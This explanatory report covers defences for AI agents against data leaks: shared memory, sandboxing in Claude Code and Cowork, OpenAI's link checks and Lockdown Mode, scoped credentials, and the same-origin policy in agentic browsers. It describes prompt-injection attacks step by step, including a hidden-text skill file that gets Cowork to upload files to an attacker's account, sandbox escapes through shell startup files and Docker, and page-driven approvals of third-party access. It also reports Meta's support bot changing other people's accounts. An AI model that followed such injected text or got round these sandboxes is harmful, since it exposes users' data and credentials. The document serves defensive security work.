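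### Leaks between users without an attacker

Shared memory can also expose one user's data to another without any prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent writes useful methods into a common file. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal someone's unpublished work.

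In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared memory exposes one user's passwords to an agent working for another. They used AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 users have accounts with services such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, and put 763 past logins into one shared memory. For each task, the agent received the five most relevant notes from that memory. Those notes included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the tasks needed. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% depending on how the system wrote and searched the notes, and only giving each user a separate store removed the problem.

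The agents rarely used these credentials. A DeepSeek model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another. But in a stress test that replaced the user's own credential with someone else's and didn't name its owner, seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in it in 4 to 15. Naming the owner in otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. When the memory was accurate, though, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the names than without them.

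Labelling a credential with its owner's name prevents honest mistakes but gives little protection in a hijacked session, because the label helps an attacker who wants Alice's password to find it. For this reason, So and colleagues treat naming as a second layer behind access control. The 84.7% figure is the important one for a reviewer working out what a session can reach, since an attacker can use any credential that gets into the context window.

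### Remedies and their costs

Developers can have the harness block memory writes once a session has read untrusted content. The block has to cover files that users upload, which was one of the gaps in ChatGPT. It also has to cover any memory manager that processes the conversation afterwards, because the manager reads the same text. But many agents read untrusted content at the start of a session. The support agent reads a ticket first every time, so it could never save a note on its own, and a person would have to write or approve every one.

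Keeping a separate memory for each user stops an injection from spreading to others through stored notes. In the MemLeak experiments, described in the survey of memory security, any one of three methods blocked leaks between users: dividing the store, filtering searches by owner, or checking the owner of each result. The owner's identity has to come from the login, because So and colleagues found that notes labeled with the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse. Separate memories don't protect the user who opened the hostile file, and ZombieAgent needed only one person's memory.

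Separating users' memory also prevents the agent from using what it learned with one customer to help the next. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users share reusable experience but keep their preferences separate. Telling the two apart is difficult. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) points out that the same kind of fact can be private for one person and not for another, so a fixed list of private categories will sometimes be wrong.

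Reviewing memories when a session loads them can catch entries that got past earlier checks. Anthropic expects classifiers that run at the start of a session to become more common. But a classifier may see only a short entry that looks like an ordinary preference, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that poisoned memories work best when they resemble useful context. Recording where each entry came from would help a reviewer notice a "user preference" that originated in a web page. People can also review memories, but they would tire of it as they do of approval requests.

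Expiry dates limit how long a poisoned memory lasts, but they also delete useful memories. AgentCore's tool for running code keeps session data for 30 days, according to AWS, and OpenClaw removes most session records after the same period. Attacks in MemoryDojo generally weakened over time, but in its mixed tasks Letta still carried out the attacker's goal in around 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions after the injection. Under a 30-day limit, if the agent rewrites a poisoned entry on day 29, the copy may last another 30 days unless the system keeps the original date.

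All these limits make the agent less useful in some way. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that an agent that freely saves and retrieves memories performs better on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

The support desk could replace its 200 shared notes with separate notes for each customer, plus a few general ones that only staff can edit. If an attacker's ticket then planted text in a note, only that attacker's later tickets would load it.

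## Confining files, network access and outgoing messages

Starting a new session doesn't remove an agent's access to files already on the computer where it runs. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can usually open whatever the developer can, including other projects and the keys to the company's servers. Restricting file access and network connections reduces what a hijacked session can read and blocks some of the ways it could send data out.

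### How the operating system refuses a command

A program opens files and connects to other computers through the operating system's kernel, which checks each request against its rules and allows or blocks it. A sandbox adds stricter rules for one program and every program it starts. An injection may get the model to write any command, but the kernel checks only which file or connection the command requests, so text in the context window can't affect whether the request is allowed.

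Claude Code sandboxes shell commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and can read almost the whole computer. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards a connection only if the hostname is on a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and in ordinary use Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain.

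Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, but an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. A reviewer can check that the sandbox is working by asking the agent to run a command that creates a file outside the permitted folders. The command should fail.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a virtual machine. Anthropic reasoned that most office workers, unlike developers, can't read shell commands, so Cowork needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine has its own kernel, files and running programs, and a hypervisor on the user's computer keeps it separate. Cowork mounts only a settings folder and the folder the user chooses, which makes them appear inside the virtual machine. An access key stored elsewhere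 on the computer is therefore absent from the virtual machine, whereas a sandboxed command in Claude Code could read it by default.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The software must also follow symbolic links (files that point to other files) before it checks a path, because a link inside the permitted folder could lead outside it.

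The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine gets a separate token with fewer permissions for one session, and revoking that token doesn't end the user's own access.

### Who can grant an exception

Some legitimate commands fail inside a sandbox, so Claude Code has a way to run them outside it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can propose rerunning it without restrictions, and a process outside the sandbox decides whether to allow this. In manual mode, that process asks the user. In auto mode, a classifier decides. In the mode that skips permission checks, the command reruns without a prompt. An earlier permission can also approve the rerun. In Anthropic's example, a rule that allows every use of `curl`, a program for sending and fetching data over the web, also allows `curl` to run outside the sandbox.

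A hijacked session can propose retrying a command outside the sandbox as easily as a normal one can. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click could let a command run outside the sandbox this way. A strict setting disables these retries, but commands the user has listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox.

In Cowork's original design, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to lift the limits. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out to let Claude still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the code that Claude runs stayed inside the virtual machine.

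The current design depends more on the application than that description suggests. Anthropic tells administrators that file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and some local connectors run directly on the user's device, where the application's permission checks control them. Injected text can't rewrite those checks, but they are newer than the hypervisor, and Anthropic reports that established isolation software held up across its products while components it built itself failed.

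| | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Claude Cowork's virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Files commands can read | Almost the whole computer, unless the user blocks paths | Mounted folders |
| Files commands can change | Project folder and temporary folder | Mounted folders, depending on the mode |
| User's credentials | Readable in files and environment variables, unless the user protects them | In the keychain, outside the virtual machine |
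| Who can let a command out | A process outside the sandbox, on the word of a user, rule or classifier | Nobody, in the original design |

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose a laptop holds a key that logs in to a company server. A hijacked session that can read the key and connect to any address can send the key to the attacker in one command. Blocking either the file or the connection would stop that command, but Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that both limits are necessary, because without file limits an agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

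If the sandbox blocks network access but leaves files writable, a hijacked session can't send the key directly, but it can add a command to the developer's shell startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox, with network access, and sends the key. The session could also edit Claude Code's settings to give the agent more access on its next run.

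For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to certain files, even in folders where commands may write. These files include its own settings, terminal start-up files and scripts that run automatically when a developer saves code. Users can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether.

Exempting a program from the sandbox can give an agent a way out. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a user may exempt it. One Docker command takes its instructions from a file in the project folder. Anthropic warns that Claude can write such a file inside the sandbox and then run it outside, with the user's full access.

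Attackers can also supply the file themselves. A project that a developer downloads may contain settings that make Claude Code run a command automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code acted on such settings at start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The attacker's command could run without the model reading anything. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before it processes a project's settings.

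By default, commands run by Claude Code can read credential files, so only the network limit prevents theft. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each file or environment variable, and can either block or mask it. With masking, the command sees a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential only in requests to approved hosts. This lets the command log in without ever holding the real credential.

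A user can mask just the secret part of a file by giving a pattern that locates it, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable by default. A hijacked session can still use a correctly masked credential to do anything that credential permits at an approved host.

The web version of Claude Code narrows that too. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy attaches the token only if the code is going to the expected project and branch.

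### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run in the main program, under separate permission rules. According to a University of Vermont guide, shell commands and built-in tools can reach the same files, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

For example, a developer might use the sandbox settings to block the file with the company's cloud credentials and to allow access to only two domains. The file block doesn't apply to the built-in file reader, and the domain limit doesn't apply to the web-fetch tool. Unless the permission rules forbid it, a hijacked session could read the credentials with the file reader, then send them out by using the web-fetch tool to fetch a web address that contains them.

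Local connectors and automatic scripts run as separate programs with the user's full access. When Claude controls the screen and opens applications, it uses the user's real desktop, and Pluto Security, quoting Anthropic, reports that Cowork does the same. Remote connectors run on other companies' servers, where a sandbox on the laptop has no effect. The support desk's tools would all work through other systems too, so a sandbox would protect its customer records no better than a separate microVM did.

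Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper called the sandbox runtime if the agent will work unattended. This puts the file tools and local connectors inside the same boundary. Anthropic doesn't consider the shell sandbox sufficient by itself for unattended work. It also warns that any environment with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that the agent can still damage code in a writable folder.

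The folders need checking after an unattended run, because a session can leave behind something that runs later. On Linux, the sandbox runtime builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect equivalent files in a project that the agent creates or downloads during the session.

Isolation can also hide an attack from the user's employer. Security software on the employee's computer can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears only as a single closed process. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

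Cowork tasks can now also run on Anthropic's servers, and some users have no local option. According to Anthropic, a cloud session can still use local files, local connectors and the browser through the desktop application while the application is open. Closing the application cuts off that access, but the cloud session continues.

### The file upload that Cowork's allowlist permitted

The Cowork flaw mentioned among the exits involved a network limit that worked as Anthropic had written it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and Willison (2026) shared it on 14 January.

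In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates and uploaded a document that appeared to contain a skill for analysing property files. The document also contained an injection in tiny white text. When the user asked Cowork to apply the skill, Claude read the injection, which contained the key to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file-storage service and instructions to upload the largest file there.

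The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every domain but had to allow Anthropic's service, because Cowork can't function without it. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list, without checking whose account would receive the file. The file, which contained financial details and partial Social Security numbers, went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve any of these steps.

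PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku. In a second demonstration, a malicious technical guide got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records by the same route. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the two cases show only that the attack can also work on a more resistant model. Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. After the Cowork disclosure, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

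Anthropic fixed the flaw with another proxy, this time inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content on the agent's behalf. Anthropic couldn't check for the token on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as any other customer's. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

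Anthropic now treats each entry on the list as a "capability grant", where it had previously seen a safe destination. Allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers. A company that allows GitHub so that an agent can download code may also be letting the agent publish code there, and anyone can open a GitHub account. For each domain, a reviewer should therefore list every function that accepts data.

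Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname that a program gives and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might therefore use an approved name to reach a different server, a technique called domain fronting. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. This is more work than keeping a list of names, but without decryption a proxy can't check whose account key a request contains.

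### How OpenAI checks outgoing links

A short list of domains wouldn't suit ChatGPT, which people use to search the whole web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two objections to a list of reputable sites: a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

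OpenAI checks the exact web address instead. Its crawler records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, and has no access to anyone's conversations. Before an agent automatically fetches an address, the system looks for it in the crawler's index. The agent can fetch the address if it is listed. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

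The reasoning is that a web address a hijacked session has just composed to include a customer's email is unlikely to have been public already. Because the check doesn't need to recognise the email as sensitive, it would work equally well for a supplier's name or an encoded password that a filter might miss.

OpenAI calls its wider defence Safe Url. It aims to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and requests confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox that prompts the user for consent if it detects unexpected communication.

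This safeguard interrupts users, sometimes unnecessarily, because many harmless addresses aren't in the index, such as a search page that includes the user's own city. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to index their sites, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT then requests confirmation for every link to them.

The guarantee covers only data in the address itself. An injection in a public page can still hijack an agent that fetches it. An agent can also leak a little data through its choice of public pages, much as Claude did in Paul's attack. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the check as a significant improvement but notes that such small leaks remain possible. It adds that the protection depends on every OpenAI product using it, and that earlier versions were missing from the company's Mac and iPhone apps.

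### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting that removes routes by which data could leave instead of inspecting what passes through them. OpenAI announced it for business, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company originally described the setting as suitable for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and unnecessary for most people.

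The table follows the feature list in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | What the setting blocks | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Live requests; only stored copies of pages remain | Current information, and some results entirely |
| Images in answers | Fetching images from the web, and often displaying any | Pictures in ordinary answers; uploads and image generation still work |
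| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Everything | Long research reports and multi-step tasks |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Network access, even if the user would approve it | Applications that need live data |
| File downloads | ChatGPT fetching files to analyse | Convenience, because the user has to upload them |
| Apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes that conflict with the protections | Some connected services, including personal finance and shopping |

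When browsing is limited to stored copies, no live web requests leave OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives none. This resembles Meta's AB configuration, in which an agent reads untrusted content and private data but can't communicate freely. An injection in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable apps in company accounts, so its effect varies more there. Administrators decide which apps and actions remain, and OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action. It rates a change made through a trusted app as high risk if the administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see it. By that test, an administrator would have had to block the creation of calendar events, the action that leaked data in the Gemini calendar attack.

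The setting also doesn't affect memory, the ability to share a conversation, or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On personal accounts, users can turn it off for a single chat. Before doing so to get a task to work, they should consider what private data the chat contains.

OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on features that stay on. For instance, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label with an explanation of the risks, but the label doesn't block anything.

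### When human approval still helps

Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

The earlier test with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness than the 93% approval rate, because most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is legitimate, so a perfectly attentive user might approve even more than 93% of requests.

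Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% among its own staff. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight, and the other 42 actions would run without approval because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Fewer prompts should make it easier to think about each one, but the figure doesn't measure how well people judge those that remain.

Those remaining prompts matter more than the old ones did, because many are requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Requests to run a command outside the sandbox or allow a new domain need careful review. If the user allows a domain and chooses not to be asked about it again, it stays accessible in later sessions, including any that an attacker hijacks.

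Approval works best when requests are rare and the person can see what will happen. An office worker can judge Safe Url's confirmation, which shows the information that would be sent, but would struggle to judge a shell command that sends the same information. The person also has to be suspicious. The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise trusted the attacker's prompt and might well have approved each step.

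Some people supervise an agent by watching it rather than approving each action. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Watching can catch a task that is slowly going wrong, but it is a poor defence against theft because the agent may have sent a file out before anyone reacts.

An employee at the support desk could approve every reply, but would probably stop reading them closely after a few hundred routine ones. Ordinary code could instead hold a reply for approval only if it contains an address or phone number from the record of someone other than the customer who opened the ticket. The employee would then see a few replies a day, each with the customer's name beside the name of the person whose details it contains. If an injection told the agent to encode those details, the code would miss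 them and the reply would go out unchecked.

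## Giving the session less data

Since a sandbox can't protect the support desk's 40,000 customer records, the company could instead limit what the look-up tool returns. If the agent's credential opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the customer database will reject a hijacked session's requests for the other 39,999.

Removing sensitive data from a session protects that data even if the model follows every injected instruction, provided the attacker can't infer it from what remains and the session can't widen its own access. Outbound channels can then stay open, because the session has no sensitive data to send. Filters and network limits instead leave the data within the session's reach and try to block it from leaving, so an attacker who finds a gap can get all of it.

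### Who sets the limit, and when

Developers have several ways to keep data or credentials from a session, and they often combine them.

| Method | Who sets the limit, and when | What a hijacked session can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for one person or task | The service that issues it, when the task starts | Read whatever that person or task can |
| Row-level database rule | An administrator writes it in advance, and the user's login supplies the identity | Read the permitted rows |
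| Short-lived token | The service that issues it, when the task starts | Use the token until it expires |
| Secret added by a proxy | Whoever configures the proxy, before the session | Use the secret at approved destinations, but not copy it |
| Placeholder for a real value | Code that replaces the value before the model reads the text | Put the placeholder in a message |

A credential scoped to one user gives the agent only that user's access rights. In the earlier example of an employee who asks for everyone's salary, the agent would have no more access to the personnel database than the employee. This barely limits what a personal email assistant can reach, because the whole mailbox belongs to its user. A credential scoped to a task is narrower. If the user selects one emailed invoice and clicks "summarise", the application can issue a credential that opens only that message.

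With a row-level rule, the database adds a condition to every query, for example that the customer number must match that of the person logged in. A query for all customers then returns only that person's row. The rule fails if the agent's credential bypasses it, as in the Supabase demonstration. It also fails if the model can change the identity that the rule checks. Some applications store the current customer's number in a variable on the database connection, and an agent that can write its own SQL may be able to change that variable.

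Expiry limits how long a token works, but not which records it can reach. Suppose the support desk's token covered all 40,000 records and a thief copied one record per second. The thief could copy 28,800 records if the token lasted eight hours, or 900 if it lasted 15 minutes. If the session can renew its token at any time, expiry limits only a thief who has copied the token elsewhere.

A proxy that adds a secret after the model has composed a request, like the one for Claude Code's GitHub token, doesn't reduce the number of records a session can read. The proxy has to add the secret where the model can't see it. If software types a password into a web form, for example, an agent that reads the page's code may still see the text even though the screen shows only dots.

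Placeholders can also stand in for personal data. Code could replace the street address in a customer's record with a label before the support agent sees it. The agent would write a reply containing the label, and the code would put the real address back when the reply is sent. But a hijacked session can put the label in a message to the attacker, so the code must check who will receive the message before it restores the address. The agent also couldn't tell a customer whether their address was in the free delivery area unless another tool checked, because it can't see the address.

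### Deciding before the attacker's text arrives

The support agent reads the ticket before it looks up a record. If it could then request a credential for whichever customer the ticket seemed to concern, whoever wrote the ticket could choose whose records the agent could reach. The company should therefore have ordinary code take the customer number from the account that opened the ticket and issue a credential for that customer before the model reads anything.

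In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested what happens when a page can influence this choice. In one scenario, the user asked a browser agent to summarise a page about a billing system. A note on the page led the agent to another site, where it approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. In another, the user asked the agent to finish any pending set-up tasks, and the page supplied a web address that would receive the account's future billing events. Both actions give someone else access that outlasts the session, so even a session with very little data of its own could expose a whole account.

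The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and without a defence they completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but it still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. On a different version of the pages, which labelled the parties, the attack succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs with the same instruction, so a tester who tried only that version would have thought the instruction worked.

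Hossen's remedy is to list exactly what the user's task authorises before the agent starts. The list specifies which application may have access to which account, or which web address may receive events, and the service compares each request with it. In all 70 attack runs, the agent sent the attacker's request and the service rejected it. The service accepted the action in all 73 control runs where the user had asked for it. In another test, the task authorised access to one account, but the page contained a request for access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the page's version in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 never submitted it.

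These results come from a test server that treated every request as coming from the signed-in user and asked for no further confirmation. The list's perfect record is unsurprising, because comparing two names is simple once someone has written down the right one. In the set-up scenario, the user named no web address, so the list was empty and the service would have refused even a legitimate address.

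### When the requester cannot log in

Account recovery needs a different source for the customer's identity because the person asking for help has lost access to the account. Meta's AI support assistant could reset Instagram passwords. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), images and videos suggest that attackers asked it to change the email address on someone else's account and then requested a password reset. They used a VPN to make their location appear close to the account owner's. Meta said on 1 June 2026 that it had fixed the problem.

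Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026) reports that Meta later confirmed 20,225 potentially compromised accounts, and that the support system had skipped email verification for six weeks. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) notes that reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication stopped the takeovers.

The attackers asked the assistant directly instead of planting text for it to find, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection. But the assistant could change accounts that the requester had no rights to, and it acted on what the requester said. Code that sent reset links only to an address already on file would have blocked these requests whatever was said in the conversation. It would also have blocked real owners who had lost their old email account, and they would have needed another way to prove their identity.

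### AirGapAgent

For many tasks, code can't work out from an account number which data to supply. A person who asks an assistant to book a doctor's appointment wants it to share some medical details but probably not their religion. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used a language model that never saw the attacker's text to choose which data to share.

The AirGapAgent paper tested an assistant that held a user's personal profile and answered questions from a third party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. In the ordinary design, one model had the whole profile and decided which questions to answer. In AirGapAgent, a first model, called the minimiser, read the user's task and the profile before any contact with the third party, and passed on only the fields it selected as necessary for the task. A second model then talked to the third party using those fields, and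 nothing the third party wrote reached the minimiser.

The researchers used a language model to invent 20 profiles, each with 26 fields ranging from name to medications, and wrote eight tasks. In each test the third party asked for one field, either plainly or with a false story that made sharing it seem appropriate. The table covers an easier set of 20 fields and six tasks, and shows how often the assistant gave away a field the task didn't call for.

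| Model | Ordinary design, plain question | Ordinary design, attack | AirGapAgent, plain question | AirGapAgent, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5.6% | 54.8% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.3% | 62.4% | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.2% | 68.6% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| Mistral Large | 11.1% | 65.2% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

The false story worked as well on the second model as on the first design, but the second model had little data to reveal. By the researchers' definition, every remaining leak was a field the minimiser should not have passed on. On the full set of fields and tasks, the minimiser never passed on Social Security numbers or medications unnecessarily, but it passed on the user's age half the time and their weekly hours of exercise 60% of the time.

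The minimiser also depended on a clear description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general subject, such as "recommendations", leaks in response to plain questions rose from 3.2% to 31.4% on average. For the task of choosing a film, they rose from 4.3% to 50%. A user who types "help me with this" gives the minimiser even less information about the task.

Withholding data made the assistant less useful. With Gemini Ultra and plain questions, the ordinary design correctly answered 98.9% of the questions the task called for, and AirGapAgent answered 88.7%. GPT-4 lost less than one percentage point, but it started at only 79.6%. If the third party has a good reason to ask for more data, such as a doctor who needs to know about a patient's habits, the second model can refer the request to the user. The user then has to judge the request, and an attacker's false story may convince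 the user too.

A withheld field can sometimes be inferred from other fields. For example, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address often contains its owner's name. But their test with open-ended questions exaggerates some leaks, because it counted any answer except a refusal as a failure. The minimiser never passed on whether the user had a pet when the task didn't need it, yet the second model refused to answer only 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, it can only have guessed or invented an answer.

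The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date, and each test consisted of a single question and answer. Gemini Ultra had an advantage over the other models because it had also decided which fields each task needed. The researchers checked its decisions by hand but kept some odd ones, such as treating holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview. Sorting 26 labelled fields is much easier than deciding which messages in a mailbox an assistant needs.

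With AirGapAgent, as with AgentDojo's method of choosing tools in advance, an attacker can still use whatever the task requires. Someone posing as the doctor's office could learn which medications the patient takes, because the appointment requires that information.

### The same-origin policy and why agents get around it

A web browser is often signed in to a person's bank, mailbox and employer while it displays pages written by strangers. The same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995 according to the University of Washington, keeps these sites apart. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (such as HTTPS), hostname and port number. A script on a page from one origin can't read a page from another, even if one page embeds the other in a frame. People can therefore open an unfamiliar site in one tab while their bank account is open in the next.

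The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but an agent reads pages and types into them much as the user does. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can move data between sites even without an attack. Suppose a page embeds a frame from another site, and the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a comment box. The summary may include the frame's contents, which the outer page's scripts could not have read.

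An attacker can cause the same thing deliberately. The user has the agent handle payment details on one site and then moves to another that contains an injection. The payment details are still in the agent's history, so the injection can make the agent copy them into the attacker's page. Wang and colleagues tested both situations on five browsers and found violations in all of them. Their remedy labels data with its origin and asks the user before the data goes to a different origin.

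The security company Trail of Bits found similar flaws. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents. The company didn't name the affected products because the vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

### What seven browsers' agents could read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. They built simple pages on two domains, each with a different fact about a fictional Alice. For example, one page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame embedded in it said that she liked horses. They asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. When an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three times in fresh chats. ChatGPT's browser, Atlas,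 appears twice in the table because they tested it with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages.

| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Reads a masked password | Types into a page for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | If logged in | Yes |
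| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | In Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

Every browser's agent could see pages as the signed-in user saw them, although Atlas's Agent Mode had to be in its logged-in setting. A "no" in the table means that the agent didn't do something, though it may have been able to. The model may have refused, in which case a better injection might succeed. In Firefox the limit is clearly outside the model, because when the user clicks a button, the browser sends the agent the text of the outer page without embedded frames.

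Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated one theft, against Atlas in Agent Mode. The injected text was on a page that embedded another site's page. The agent summarised both pages and typed the summary into a form on the outer page, which automatically sent it to the attacker's server. An embedded page could also attack the page around it. That version is more worrying because many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside other pages, but a mailbox or news site may display a stranger's advertisement.

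The researchers used their own test pages and a simplified injection, so the theft shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across frames and type into pages. Basic injections failed on all three, and the researchers didn't try to develop better ones. In these browsers, protection between sites depends on how well the model resists injection.

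The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied when the paper came out, though according to a later University of Washington account, Perplexity also declined the report. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work.

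The researchers recommend avoiding these browsers for now. That advice is easy to follow for someone who only wants an occasional summary, but less helpful to a company whose staff already use them and which needs to decide what the agents may see. Firefox's agent was the least risky in the study, but also the most limited.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Shortly before these tests, Google had announced a way to limit which sites an agent can read. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome can't confine an agent to a single origin because one task often needs several sites, such as a recipe page and a grocery shop. Each session therefore has two sets of origins. The agent can only read pages from the read-only set, but it can also click and type on pages from the read-writable set.

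If an embedded frame comes from an origin outside both sets, Chrome doesn't show its contents to the model. In the recipe example, an injection in an advertisement would not enter the context window, and the user's bank would be out of reach. Data from the permitted sites can go only to sites in the read-writable set. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome also checks that the address is already public, much as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

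The agent's main model proposes origins for the sets, and a separate component, the gating function, approves only those relevant to the user's task. The gating function never sees web content, so an injection can't address it directly. An injection can still influence the proposals, though, because the main model reads web pages. A hijacked session could propose the user's mailbox during a shopping task, supposedly to find an order confirmation, and the gating function would have to reject the proposal as irrelevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

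Chrome's first version was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Gemini could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about two months later.

Even the full design would leave some data exposed, because data can still move between sites that belong to the same task. Suppose a user asks the agent to answer a question on a public forum using information from their email. The task needs both sites, and the agent has to write to the forum, where anyone may have posted an injection. The sets would protect the user's bank account but not their email.

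Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, including banks, and before it signs in to a site with a saved password. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

### ChatGPT's logged-out mode

OpenAI offers Atlas users a simpler limit, a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. OpenAI says the agent won't be logged in to any of the user's accounts without specific approval. While logged out, the agent gets roughly the same pages a stranger would, so an embedded page from the user's bank would contain a login form instead of a balance.

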